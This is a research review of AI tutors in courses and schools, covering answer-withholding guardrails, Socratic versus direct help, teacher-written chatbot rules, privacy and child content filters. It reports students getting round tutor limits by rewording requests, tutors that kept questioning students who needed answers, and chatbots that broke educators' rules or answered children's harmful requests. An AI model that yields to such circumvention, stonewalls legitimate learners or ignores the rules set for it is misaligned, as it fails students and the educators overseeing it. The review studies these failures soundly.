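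The Berlin trial found no benefit from a ten-minute delay, although its students had no exercises to copy. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) tested a longer delay in a university course on mathematical proof, where some students were randomly given AI support earlier than others. Those with early access earned higher homework scores while they had the support, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a midterm without AI. Once everyone had access, less confident students used the AI more, and students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. As in the programming lab, the lower scores could mean that struggling students asked for more help. *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, a trial registered in April 2026, is designed to vary when 16- to 18-year-olds receive an AI solution and whether it is correct.

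Usage limits have done no better so far. Azimi (2026), in *AI literacy over tool design*, randomly assigned 33 master's students in data analysis to use either a coach that gave hints or any AI tools they liked. The coach wrote no code and allowed 25 hints and 15 minutes of use per session. After seven weeks, the groups had similar assignment scores and similar gains on a short test of concepts, though a pilot this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

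Students managed their hint budgets badly. Some used most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the hard ones, while others finished with most of theirs unused. Even in the classroom, the limit led a few stuck students to look at an outside, unrestricted AI tool on classmates' screens. The budget also had an effect that Azimi had not planned, as some students using open chatbots at home caught themselves asking whether a question was worth a hint.

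Hou and colleagues tested a tutor that increases its help in steps. When a student is stuck on a decision, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount, the tutor asks about it, then adds a specific hint, then works through a similar case. If none of this helps, it makes that one decision for the student and writes the code for it. It returns to the lightest help as soon as the student uses what it has offered.

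In the experiment, 131 adults completed three Python tasks: one with this stepwise tutor, one with an assistant that wrote code on request, and one with a tutor that only asked questions unless the student gave up or stayed stuck too long. The stepwise tutor gave the full answer in 6% of sessions, compared with 16% for the questioning tutor and 60% for the assistant. On a five-point scale, students rated their frustration at 2.4 with the stepwise tutor, 2.7 with the questioning tutor and 2.0 with the assistant.

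The 6% figure makes the stepwise tutor look stricter than it was, because it counts only complete answers. In 48% of sessions, that tutor placed some of its own work, such as a plan or a piece of code, in the student's workspace. This was twice as often as the unrestricted assistant did, and the tutor also wrote more code overall. Students had to make or attempt more of the decisions before they received this work, which may be what matters for learning. Hou and colleagues did not test what students could do afterwards without the tutor. They also analysed only people who had completed all three tasks, so the comparison leaves out those most likely to give up.

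## A trial of Socratic and direct help in guarded tutors

Kapoor and colleagues offered the "See Solution" button in the programming lab because they worried that strict guardrails would push students towards ChatGPT, but the lab could not show whether this happens. Two of them then worked with Eastwood and colleagues on a trial in autumn 2025 that addressed the question. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four guarded tutors, all instructed not to give full solutions, and afterwards asked the students whether they had used another chatbot.

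### Four tutors for the same three tasks

The students were in the last two weeks of an introductory Python course at a large public university in the United States. They had a week to complete Python versions of the three tasks from the earlier lab. They were instructed to use the chatbot, and those who finished the tasks and a survey earned 0.5% extra credit.

All four tutors ran on GPT-4o and looked identical. Two gave direct help through brief explanations without complete code. The other two were Socratic and were instructed to use only questions. One tutor of each kind had full context (the problem statement and the student's current code), and the other had only the chat.

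| Tutor | Students | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | Messages per problem | Characters per message | Fully explained the grid bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, full context | 37 | 4.27 | 4.1 | 81 | 67% |
| Direct, chat only | 32 | 4.16 | 4.7 | 126 | 61% |
| Socratic, full context | 30 | 3.53 | 5.1 | 54 | 48% |
| Socratic, chat only | 33 | 4.12 | 11.1 | 69 | 50% |

The ratings differed significantly (p = 0.007), and the Socratic tutor with full context scored well below the rest. Students in that group also found the tutor the most stressful and the least useful for understanding the problems, but those differences could be due to chance. Of the 132 students, 128 solved all three tasks, so failure to finish doesn't explain the low rating.

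Oddly, the Socratic tutor was less popular when it could see the problem. Students whose Socratic tutor could see only the chat sent more than twice as many messages as anyone else, yet they rated it almost as highly as the direct tutors, so extra effort can't be the whole reason for the dislike. Students may have more patience with questions from a tutor that plainly can't see their code than from one that can. The tutor without the problem statement may also have given more away, since it had less information for judging how close a hint came to the solution. Eastwood and colleagues don't report how closely each tutor followed its instructions, and with about 30 students in a group, the pattern may not recur.

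### What students understood afterwards

Right after the tasks, students saw the faulty grid function again in a survey and were asked to find the error and explain their fix. For a full explanation, they had to state that the function reads past the edge of the grid and how to prevent it. Of the 128 students who answered, 57% gave a full explanation, 30% found the error but explained it poorly, and 11% did not find it.

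Based on the published percentages, about 64% of students with a direct tutor gave a full explanation, compared with 49% of those with a Socratic one. By a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one trial in twelve, so the result is only a hint that the Socratic questions taught less. The survey asked about a bug that students had just fixed, so a direct tutor may have described it in words they could repeat a few minutes later. Nobody tested whether students could find a similar error in new code or remember this one a month later.

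Attrition limits all of these results. Of the 598 students in the course, 254 signed up and 132 remained in the analysis. The researchers assigned tutors evenly at sign-up, about 63 students per group, then excluded people who withheld consent, did not finish, never used the chatbot or had faulty logs. The group using the Socratic tutor with full context ended up smallest (30), and the group using the direct tutor with full context ended up largest (37). Any students who lost patience with their assigned tutor and quit the study would be missing from the results, though they were the most important ones to count.

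### Why students went to other chatbots

Twenty of the 132 students (15%) said they had used another chatbot. The share was 23% in the group whose Socratic tutor had full context and between 9% and 15% in the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.48). Seven of that group's 30 students used another chatbot, compared with about four expected at the other groups' average rate, so this trial's evidence that strictness drives students away comes from about three students. By a rough calculation, the true rate in that group could be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower to 27 points higher than in the others. Students reported their own use and had been told to use the course's tutor, so the real figures may be higher.

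Seventeen of the twenty complained of inadequate guidance, meaning too little support or explanations that were too general or inflexible. Four said the tutor went in circles, and two said it forgot the context. One student called the Socratic tutor with full context "super rigid". Another described the "circle reasoning" of a tutor that kept answering questions with questions. Some of these complaints are about withheld answers, but others are about poor tutoring, and students with direct tutors also went elsewhere.

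The trial didn't include an open chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how many students would have used ChatGPT whatever the course gave them. Many probably would have. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a course that provided its own tutor, AstroTutor, but let students use other AI tools too. Of the students who reported their AI use, 90% used ChatGPT. They typically used AstroTutor for theory and ChatGPT for coding, partly because general models gave more direct responses. Using ChatGPT therefore didn't necessarily mean that a student had abandoned the course's tutor.

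A longer and larger study shows more clearly why students give up on a Socratic tutor. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) followed 309 students through a semester of cybersecurity exercises, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable website. The tutor was told to act as a Socratic mentor. It had access to the student's latest file and recent commands, but not to the solutions. In the end-of-semester survey, 168 of 293 students (57%) said they had stopped using it or cut back. The most common reason, given by 77 students, was that it was bad at the harder exercises. Another 28 found it repetitive, 20 said it was wrong or misleading, and nine found it vague. Only 13 said they had switched to other resources, such as the course's Discord server or ChatGPT.

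Most of these students seem to have left because the tutor couldn't help them, rather than because it refused to. Students asked outright for a solution in only 3.5% of all messages. Still, the two causes are hard to separate, because a model that may only ask questions is likely to give repetitive and vague replies when it can't solve the problem itself. One student moved to a newer ChatGPT model because the tutor did not seem to think hard. A better model might have resolved that complaint without any change to the guardrails. The count of 13 is also a minimum, since the survey asked why students had stopped using the tutor and not what they used instead.

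Students who used the guarded tutor in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* slightly preferred it to general chatbots for learning and exam preparation. They especially valued its consistency with the course and its use of earlier parts of the conversation. These are only survey opinions, but they suggest that limits on a tutor don't necessarily drive students away.

Some students will leave any tutor that makes them work, as the answer-seekers did in the small physics class, where the Socratic tutor helped only willing students. The instructor, Larry Engelhardt, based this account on his own impressions, because his end-of-semester survey drew a single response. If he is right, a pedagogical guardrail is least useful for the students it is meant to restrain. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, he concludes that limits in the tool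 can't replace changes to assessment. He now combines weekly coding quizzes without AI with ten-minute oral examinations in which students defend their projects.

Students can also get around a guardrail without leaving the tutor. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that they can reword a request or ask more bluntly, which has few social consequences with a chatbot. One cybersecurity student asked for the commands six times, with small variations, until the tutor had supplied enough to solve the exercise. In the Sydney comparison, where students resisted the stricter Socratic tutor more, Kobler and colleagues found that students most often ignored the guidance (49.0%), followed by rewording the question (20.8%) and demanding the answer (18.3%). Counting departures therefore misses much of this resistance. Strict guardrails plausibly drive some students to outside tools, but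 no one has yet shown that they drive away more students than milder guardrails do, or that an open course chatbot would have kept those students.

### When a student stays stuck

Ahtisham and colleagues' study of a chemistry tutor shows how students end up going in circles. They counted a student as stuck after a wrong, vague or unsure answer or a request for help, and as recovered if the next message was completely correct. Students recovered 39.7% of the time after the first stuck message, 26.2% after the third and 18.8% from the sixth on. Those who asked for help had the highest recovery rate at first, 47.0%, but ended with the lowest, 12.5%.

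Asking a question also helped less the longer a student stayed stuck. At the first stuck message, students were 20 percentage points more likely to recover if the tutor asked one of its scripted questions, but by the fourth the advantage was 3 points. The advantage of addressing the student's error grew from 5 points to 12. However, students who are still stuck at the fourth message differ from those who recovered at once, and a correct next message is a weak measure of learning.

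One session in five ended before the student had sent ten messages or reached the calculation. In these sessions the tutor mostly asked which concepts were relevant. After a turn on planning a strategy, the conversation went back to concepts 60% of the time, compared with 18% among students who reached the calculation. The tutor followed a script for when to move on, so when a student couldn't name the concept, it asked the question again in another form. The students who quit may have been weaker to begin with, but the repeated questioning is unlikely to have helped them.

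Simply telling a tutor not to give answers probably makes such loops more likely. Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 moments when students were stuck and generated replies from a tutor without limits and from one told only to guide the student and not give the answer. They compared both with the chemistry tutor's actual replies. In one case, a student had to relate the mass of a cobalt sample to the masses of its two isotopes, and guessed that the sample's mass was greater than both. The tutor without limits set out the whole calculation. The tutor told only to guide replied with two more questions. The chemistry tutor explained that the sample's mass is a weighted average, so it falls between the two isotopes' masses, then asked what the student could do with that.

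Across the 150 cases, the tutor with the bare instruction asked a question every time and never gave even a partial answer. The chemistry tutor, with its five-part prompt, gave a partial answer or hint in 39.3% of replies and a direct answer in 19.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two simulated tutors ran on GPT-5.6 and the real one on GPT-4o, and no student responded to the simulated replies. But it suggests that a developer who writes only "do not give the answer" leaves open what the tutor will do instead.

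Telling the model to ask fewer questions has its own drawback. *EduWild* (2026) reports that, in tests of ten teacher-configured chatbots, instructions to curb excessive questioning appeared to make the chatbots give answers sooner. The human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* could step in when a pupil lost patience with the questions. An AI tutor without a human supervisor needs a rule for when to stop asking, and some recent designs have one.

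### Disliked help that may teach more

Students in the Turkish and Berlin trials judged their own learning badly, so a low rating for a Socratic tutor doesn't settle whether they learn from it. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a study with a more favourable result. In *Pacing for Mastery*, Tran, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave students in introductory computing courses a fast, medium or slow assistant. The slow, Socratic assistant significantly increased learning, most of all for students who knew least beforehand. Faster help benefited more advanced students at first, but they forgot enough to cancel the gain. A survey taken minutes after the task, like the one in the four-tutor trial, would have captured the early benefit of fast help but not the forgetting. The medium assistant, whose instructions resembled those instructors typically write, produced no significant improvement.

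Students don't always dislike Socratic help, either. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults online who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Everyone practised on three such problems, such as one about a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate. After each attempt, some saw the correct equation, some saw it with a general or personalised explanation, and some chatted with a Socratic tutor. The tutor led them to the right equation after 64% of their errors.

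On harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the groups that got explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. They had also expected the Socratic sessions to feel more demanding because they took longer (13.3 minutes instead of about 7), but participants found them less frustrating, by 0.39 SD. The evidence for the learning gain is weaker than the evidence for the difference in frustration. The gain only just reached significance (p = 0.048), did not extend to two other kinds of problem, and may be partly due to the extra time.

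This tutor differed from the unpopular one in ways a designer could copy. It stepped in after an error instead of waiting for a question, worked from the correct equation and an explanation, and gave the answer if six replies had not produced a correct equation. The participants were also paid adults with three short problems, who had less reason to resent a delay than a student with an assignment due. Asher and colleagues did not test which of the tutor's features mattered.

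Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, randomly assigned students in a graduate robotics course in Switzerland to a Socratic tutor or to one that made them improve a poorly worded request before it would answer. In the first of three lab sessions, the Socratic group did worse on the programming tasks by 0.8 SD. By the third, the two groups did equally well on the tasks, and the Socratic group gained 0.72 SD more between the tests before and after the session, even though it rated its tutor lower for learning. Much of that larger gain was catching up, since the Socratic group started the session 0.52 SD behind and finished about 0.2 SD ahead. The analysis covered only the 66 of 172 enrolled students who took part in the third session.

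The course then gave everyone a chatbot without either kind of guidance for a three-week project. Among the 52 students who volunteered to use it, 13 of the 29 from the Socratic group used it mainly to understand the material, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. Project teams with more students who used it this way did better in an oral examination than teams with more students who mainly asked for help with errors. The numbers are small, and Brender and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. If the result holds up, a Socratic tutor could be worth having even for students who later switch to ChatGPT, because some of them would use it better.

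## What instructors choose when they design a course chatbot

An instructor who sets up a course chatbot has to fit it to a syllabus and a budget, and students will complain if it doesn't help them. Three such chatbots, CodeHelp, CodeAid and PeteChat, are all designed to withhold solutions, but they differ in what they give students instead. Their designers relied more on complaints, logs and staff experience than on test scores.

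### Two early tutors that withheld code

When Liffiton and colleagues designed CodeHelp in 2023, they had two reasons from earlier research to distrust a chatbot without guardrails. In one study they cite, 99% of GPT-3.5's replies to students' requests for help contained code. In another, students with a built-in code generator submitted its code unchanged 49% of the time.

Besides filtering out code, Liffiton and colleagues allowed no follow-up questions. Students filled in a form with their code, any error message and a question, and each request started a new conversation. The designers knew this made the tool less useful, but they judged that a model becomes more likely to give false or harmful replies as a conversation goes on.

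One of the researchers used CodeHelp in an introductory course that 52 students completed in spring 2023. About half the class used it in any given week, and 95% of the 45 survey respondents wanted it in future computer science courses. When asked about drawbacks, 14 students said it was difficult to use, often because they didn't understand a problem well enough to ask about it. The lack of solution code was not among the main complaints, which is encouraging for guardrails, though students may have been polite about a tool their own instructor had helped build.

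Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024) tried a similar policy on a larger scale with CodeAid, which ran for 12 weeks in a second-year C programming course with about 700 students. Students could ask general questions or questions about their code, or have CodeAid explain code, help fix it or help write it. When a student wanted help fixing a program, the model wrote a corrected version that the student never saw, then listed its changes and the reasons for them. When a student wanted help writing a program, it outlined the steps in plain language.

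The course banned other AI tools for coursework, but only 372 students used CodeAid. Of the 300 who let the researchers analyse their questions, about half asked fewer than ten. Only 4% of requests were for help writing code. CodeAid's feature for this produced no code, so students may have seen little point in it, or they may have written their programs alone or with ChatGPT.

Halfway through the course, the researchers interviewed eight students and analysed five weekly surveys. Students liked that the chatbot explained things clearly and was always available, but they often found its replies too short. They asked for example code, documentation, the line numbers of errors and more chances to ask follow-up questions. The researchers discussed the feedback with the instructor and kept the rule against showing solutions.

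Their compromise was pseudo-code, a structured outline of a program in close to ordinary language. The model wrote real code, which stayed hidden from students, and a second step turned it into pseudo-code with an explanation of each line. CodeAid also began highlighting the lines to fix in a faulty program and showing standard documentation, with code examples, for functions a student might need.

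How much of the answer pseudo-code gives away depends on the course. The CodeAid students had already studied Python and Java, so turning an outline into C was a large part of what they still had to learn. Beginners often find planning the steps hardest, and the same pseudo-code would do most of that planning for them.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues also interviewed eight university educators and drew four recommendations from the whole project. Two of the recommendations involve competing goals. One is to make questions easier to ask while keeping students thinking, and the other is to avoid direct answers while keeping students motivated. A designer still has to decide how to balance these goals in a particular course.

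### PeteChat before and after its homework guardrails

A team at Purdue University faced the same decision with PeteChat, an assistant for an undergraduate Python course. In autumn 2025, students used a version without homework guardrails. *Tutor, Not Solver* (June 2026) analyses 31 of their conversations with it, which contain 142 student messages and 142 replies.

| Share of messages | Exam preparation | Homework | Mini-project | All |
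|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student asked for a direct answer | 6.4% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Student tested the chatbot's boundaries | 10.6% | 22.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Reply gave a hint first | 0% | 40.0% | 64.4% | 34.5% |
| Reply gave a direct solution | 4.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Reply refused or enforced a limit | 2.1% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 5.6% |

The early PeteChat gave 49 hints and only six direct solutions, and it sometimes refused requests, so it was not really an open chatbot. This may be because the designers had programmed their first prototype to guide students with hints and Socratic questions. StudyChat, by comparison, gave complete solutions in more than half of its replies. PeteChat's logs therefore can't show how students would use a chatbot that readily did their homework.

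The designers concluded from the logs that PeteChat needed homework guardrails, but six solutions in 142 replies is weak evidence for that. They also relied on two teaching assistants, who said that homework scores were often above 95% while exam performance had dropped. The teaching assistants blamed heavy reliance on tools like ChatGPT, but limits on PeteChat don't restrict students' use of those tools.

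In the redesigned version, instructors mark which assignments are open. When a question matches one of them, PeteChat refuses to give a complete solution, offers hints that follow the instructor's method and displays a reminder about academic integrity. If the student persists, it offers to explain the underlying concepts or suggests office hours. For debugging, it explains the error message and asks what the student thinks is wrong before giving further hints.

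Another change limits access to staff. Before students can contest a mark, they must read an explanation based on the marking criteria and write down why they think the mark is wrong. Teaching assistants had complained about the time they spent on unjustified requests. The step may teach students to read the criteria, but it could discourage some who have a good case.

In the logs, the researchers found no student message that clearly built on a hint, even though 49 replies gave a hint first, which is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on hints. Only two messages reflected on the student's own performance. In response, the designers added prompts for students to set goals and short questions about how well they understood the material. The designers based these features on theories of how students manage their own learning but have not yet tested whether the features work.

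They measured no learning outcomes for the rest of the redesign either. Four people evaluated the prototype: the two teaching assistants, an interface specialist and a developer from the project team. The university extended PeteChat to more Python courses in spring 2026, but *Tutor, Not Solver* reports no results from them.

### What instructors ask for

Instructors who are free to choose don't necessarily put guardrails first. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke Bots*, asked ten university instructors and teaching assistants in science, technology and mathematics to sort ten cards by priority. Each card named something they could customise in a course chatbot, and participants could mark at most three as high priorities.

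Six of the ten participants gave course materials high priority, and the other four gave them medium priority. Seven gave guardrails medium priority, and only two gave them high priority according to the paper's table of rankings (one according to its text). Participants generally expected developers to build in safety and accuracy, and wanted to put their own effort into matching the chatbot to the course. One physics instructor was annoyed when a chatbot used a different symbol for a quantity than the class did.

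The ranking understates the instructors' interest in pedagogical guardrails because the researchers split these between two cards. The guardrails card gave "no direct answers" as an example, while the teaching strategy card mentioned hints and Socratic questions. Six participants gave teaching strategy high priority, and five of them put guardrails in the middle. An instructor who wanted a tutor that gives hints could easily have sorted the cards that way.

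Some instructors wanted the chatbot to make work harder for students. One hoped for "some friction" instead of ChatGPT's direct answers, to support students who were trying but struggling. Another was wary of a chatbot that adapts to each student, because students sometimes "need to stumble upon some things". A third wanted it to insist that students test their code.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, showed six computer science instructors in China how 16 students used AI, then asked them which tasks should have guardrails. Five wanted guardrails on by default when a student asks for an essay or the answers to a quiz. For questions about a concept or a paper, instructors wanted the chatbot to answer directly, and several wanted it to then ask the student to explain the idea back. They also accepted AI corrections to quiz answers that students had first attempted alone.

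The same request can be acceptable in one course and not in another. One instructor banned copied code in programming-language courses but encouraged it in software engineering, where writing code is only one part of developing a product. Another accepted essays written entirely by AI if students also handed in their prompts, arguing that students who misunderstood the assignment would write poor prompts and get poor essays.

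The proposed guardrail for essays was fairly mild. The chatbot would ask the student for the central argument and the content of each section, then draft an outline from the answers. Three instructors would let it write the full essay after that, because the student would already have done the thinking they cared about.

The instructors preferred default guardrails to an optional study mode because, as one put it, students who want to learn "will engage regardless of mode" and the rest will switch to a chatbot that gives answers. This argument also counts against default guardrails, since students can switch to an outside tool as easily as they can change modes. Six of the 16 students said they would switch to another tool or stop using the chatbot if it refused at least one kind of task.

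Instructors suggested keeping such students with encouragement, points for answering the chatbot's questions, and a promise to give the correct solution at the end. Lin and colleagues did not test any of these. The fencing-problem trial offers some indirect support for the promise, because a Socratic tutor that eventually gave the answer caused less frustration than explanations did.

Students defended their right to choose, but four of the five who used AI to solve quizzes admitted copying answers close to a deadline and not going back to them. Two students said getting both the reasoning and the answer made them less willing to attempt a problem. A limit could help those two even though they had objected to it, but interviews with so few people can't show how common their experience is.

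### When teachers write the rules themselves

Some newer platforms let teachers write a chatbot's instructions in ordinary language. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 27 US middle-school teachers who each built a chatbot at a summer workshop. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to write their chatbots' purpose and rules, choose a model and try the chatbots out.

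The rules were mainly about teaching. In the field for rules, 24 teachers described a strategy, such as step-by-step guidance, and 14 set restrictions, such as giving no direct answers or staying on topic. Riahi and colleagues give no example of a procedure for a pupil in distress. Like the university instructors who expected safety to be built in, these teachers apparently left content guardrails to the developer.

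A model then scored the chatbots' replies against what each teacher had written. Of the 27 chatbots, 24 responded adequately to the messages they received and 22 kept to the character and tone the teacher had chosen. Only 19 (70.4%) followed their rules adequately, and 16 (59.3%) fulfilled their purpose. The figure for purpose may be too low, because a purpose can describe a whole project while each reply deals with one question. The messages came from teachers trying out their own chatbots, so fewer chatbots might have followed their rules with pupils who wanted answers.

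The choice of model also affected whether a chatbot followed the rules. One teacher instructed a chatbot not to give the answer, then found that one model followed the instruction and another did not. A guardrail that works today may fail after the school or the platform changes the model.

*EduWild* (October 2026) shows how such chatbots behave with their intended users. During an online training programme, 85 educators in higher education built 217 chatbots and put 35 into use, mostly with students. The researchers had a model check 900 conversations against the educators' instructions. They then tested the ten most used chatbots on 200 paid college students. Half of the students used a version with extra instructions meant to prevent the six most common failures.

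| Failure | Real conversations | Test, original version | Test, extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Did not explain what it could do | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked too many questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Did something the educator had forbidden | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
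| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Kept guiding a student who needed an answer | 5.7% | 17.5% | 0.8% |

The most common failure was leaving out a step, such as an opening check on what the student knew or a closing summary. Chatbots broke explicit bans less often, at a rate of 16.6%, but not every educator had written a ban, so the rate among those who had may be much higher. A teacher who wants a tutor to diagnose a mistake before helping should probably worry as much about the tutor skipping the diagnosis as about it giving away the answer. In 57% of the conversations where a chatbot gave the answer too early, it had also failed to find out what the student already knew.

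Chatbots varied widely around these averages. One gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations, which by a rough calculation is 61 of the about 77 conversations with early answers in the whole dataset. Two others accounted for about four fifths of the conversations in which a chatbot kept guiding for too long. Even when the average is low, a teacher's own chatbot may be an exception.

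The extra instructions cut the average number of target failures per conversation by 65%, from 1.41 to 0.49. They included a summary of what the educator expected students to do, which a model extracted from the original prompt. With 100 students in each group, the rise in early answers could easily be due to chance. The participants were paid to play a role and had no assignment due, so the test is weak evidence of how well the limits would work against students determined to get answers.

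The platform had a setting that discouraged direct answers, and educators turned it on for 8.3% of all the chatbots and 22.9% of those in use. Educators who left it off were not necessarily indifferent, because many chatbots were for planning lessons or looking up information, and educators could also put such a rule in their written instructions.

### Control, set-up time and consistency

The more precisely instructors want to control a tutor, the more they have to write and check. CodeHelp needed almost no preparation, while the guarded tutor in the Turkish trial needed teachers' notes on every problem. PeteChat falls between the two, since staff upload course documents and mark which assignments are open.

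Several educators said such work could discourage them. In the *Bespoke Bots* interviews, one added easy set-up as a high priority and another added low cost. At the middle-school workshop, one teacher said of some settings, "I didn't understand what they were supposed to do", and others asked for examples. A limit on the length of the purpose statement annoyed some teachers but made one of them write more precisely.

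Sharing chatbot set-ups could save instructors time, and all ten participants in Hou and colleagues' interviews were willing to share theirs. One warned that the hard part is fitting a colleague's materials into another class. The differences between the chatbots in *EduWild* also suggest caution, because an instructor who reuses a set-up inherits its failures and may not notice them without reading the chatbot's conversations.

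Instructors also disagreed about whether every student should get the same tutor. An interaction design instructor wanted a common structure so that students could compare their work and collaborate. A data science instructor preferred a chatbot that recognised gaps in a student's background and explained what was missing. The students in Lin and colleagues' study wanted to decide for themselves, and even one student using another chatbot can undermine a common structure.

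Two middle-school teachers planned to start students with a tutor that explains more, then move them to a coach that mostly prompts as they gained experience. The plan assumes that beginners need more help, but in *Pacing for Mastery* beginners gained most from the slow Socratic assistant. A teacher who loosens the guardrails for beginners may therefore be loosening them for the wrong group, at least in introductory programming.

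### Oversight and students' privacy

Someone has to read students' messages to check whether a tutor follows its rules. CodeHelp showed instructors the username beside each question, so they could easily spot students who were struggling. Yet students particularly valued being able to ask for help privately. One wrote of asking even "dumb" questions "to avoid embarrassing myself in front of the Professor". The professor could have read all of those questions, and students who realise this may ask less.

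CodeAid's designers gave more weight to privacy. The course instructor saw students' questions and the replies without names, and the researchers kept participation confidential. An instructor can use such a record to find a topic that confuses the class or a reply that reveals too much, but not to contact the student who asked.

The middle-school teachers wanted to know which pupils were stuck, off task or falling behind. They preferred a summary and alerts to reading every conversation, partly to save time. One cautioned that parents might not want a teacher "watching what my kid's doing at all times". Alerts can reduce how much a teacher reads, but the system still has to analyse everything a pupil writes.

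Privacy also depends on whether students' messages go to the company that supplies the model. PeteChat runs on the university's own computers, and its designers switched to a local filter for inappropriate messages after using OpenAI's moderation tools in early tests. This keeps students' messages away from an outside company, but the university has to maintain the system and may have to accept a weaker model. School districts also vet new tools. One middle-school teacher described a "very intense approval process," and another said that privacy required additional vetting.

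### Students with no other tool

A course chatbot can give every student at least some help, including those who can't pay for a better one, and it can be cheap to run. Liffiton and colleagues estimated in 2023 that CodeHelp would cost under $10 in model fees for 50 students over a semester. Using the more capable GPT-4 would have cost about 25 times as much, so a tight budget can leave students with a less accurate tutor.

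Discomfort, as well as money, can keep students from getting help. CodeHelp and CodeAid both began partly from the concern that some students are uncomfortable approaching an instructor. Women were a minority in the CodeAid course, but they asked an average of 34 questions, compared with 18 for men. A few heavy users can change such averages a lot, and the figures don't show whether women were getting less help elsewhere. Still, the difference suggests that an optional tool can be especially useful to people who are outnumbered in a course. In schools, students may have trouble getting access to a tool in the first place. Some of the middle-school teachers worried about a lack of devices or found that the school network blocked parts of the platform.

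Guardrails complicate the case for equal access because they most restrict students who have no other tool. A student with a paid subscription can use the course tutor for hints and a stronger model for finished answers. One participant in Lin and colleagues' study gave the same essay prompt to several models and combined the results. A classmate who has only the guarded tutor can't do this. When a course bans outside tools, as the CodeAid course did, students who obey the rule are at the same disadvantage.

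Whether this is unfair depends partly on how the course gives marks. A student with only the guarded tutor may get lower marks than classmates who copied if homework counts for a lot, but may do better than them if supervised exams decide the result and the guardrail protects learning. The available logs can't show how often either happens, because *EduWild*'s conversations have no user identifiers and *Tutor, Not Solver* doesn't report which students had access to paid tools.

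## Content filters in tutors for children

The case for open chatbots comes mostly from work with adults, such as StudyChat's participants, who had agreed to share their conversations with researchers. A ten-year-old usually uses whatever tutor the school provides and has little idea what an unfiltered model might reply. A candid record of children's questions would still be useful to teachers, but it would probably include signs of abuse or self-harm, and an adult who reads those has to act on them. A school can keep such a record without letting the model answer everything, so the benefit of seeing what children ask is a stronger reason to keep logs than to allow open answers.

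Children also take personal problems to the chatbots they use for homework. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult. Common Sense Media, the US non-profit behind that survey, says 37% of tweens and teens have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) notes that a child may start with a homework question and end up telling the chatbot about a problem with a friend. A pedagogical guardrail could even be a hindrance then, if the tutor responds to the disclosure with another leading question.

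### What Rori's filter caught

Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, has one of the better-documented content filters, though it dates from 2023 and 2024 and ran on GPT-3.5. The filter asked pupils to rephrase low-risk messages, and it ended the chat and emailed staff after high-risk ones. In a review before launch, 17 educators and designers identified 39 messages that the filter should have flagged, and Levonian and Henkel used these to set the threshold for each category. With only 39 messages for eleven categories, some thresholds must have been based on very few examples, all written by adults imitating difficult pupils.

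In December 2023, 109 pupils in six classrooms tried the conversation, and the filter flagged nothing. The highest score for any pupil's message was 0.045 out of 1, for a typo. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen conversations and found no harmful messages that the filter had missed.

They then released the conversation to pupils using Rori outside school. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 of them sent 54,384 messages. About 170 messages (0.31%) scored at least 0.1 in some category, and the filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000. Harassment accounted for most of the high scores, followed by sexual content. The team judged that every flagged message deserved a corrective response. The one high-risk alert was a false alarm, because the message contained violent language but no sign of self-harm.

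The model's own messages caused little trouble, and none scored above 0.044. In 40 conversations, pupils wrote something dubious that fell below the thresholds but called for caution or correction. The model responded appropriately in 37 of these and ignored the problem or equivocated in three. The conversations were short and structured, which probably helped.

These counts are less informative about serious disclosures. Levonian and Henkel argue that ending the chat and passing it to a person is more ethical than letting a model generate its own reply to a child in danger. They admit that an abrupt ending is not ideal, and suggest connecting the pupil to a live supporter or a contact at school. No true high-risk message triggered the procedure during the release, so the researchers could not learn how well it worked. For the wider release, they describe checking unflagged messages that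 scored near the thresholds, but not a random sample of the rest, which could include serious disclosures in words that score low.

### What pupils asked a general teaching chatbot

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) examines chatbot logs from Singapore, with 282 messages from one science class and 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot that several teachers used. One pupil wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" Pupils also asked about sex, swore at the chatbot, tried out racist slurs, and asked how to make crimes legal, such as pickpocketing a teacher. The chatbot refused some requests but answered others, including one for pornographic websites, and it thanked a pupil for a compliment that contained an expletive.

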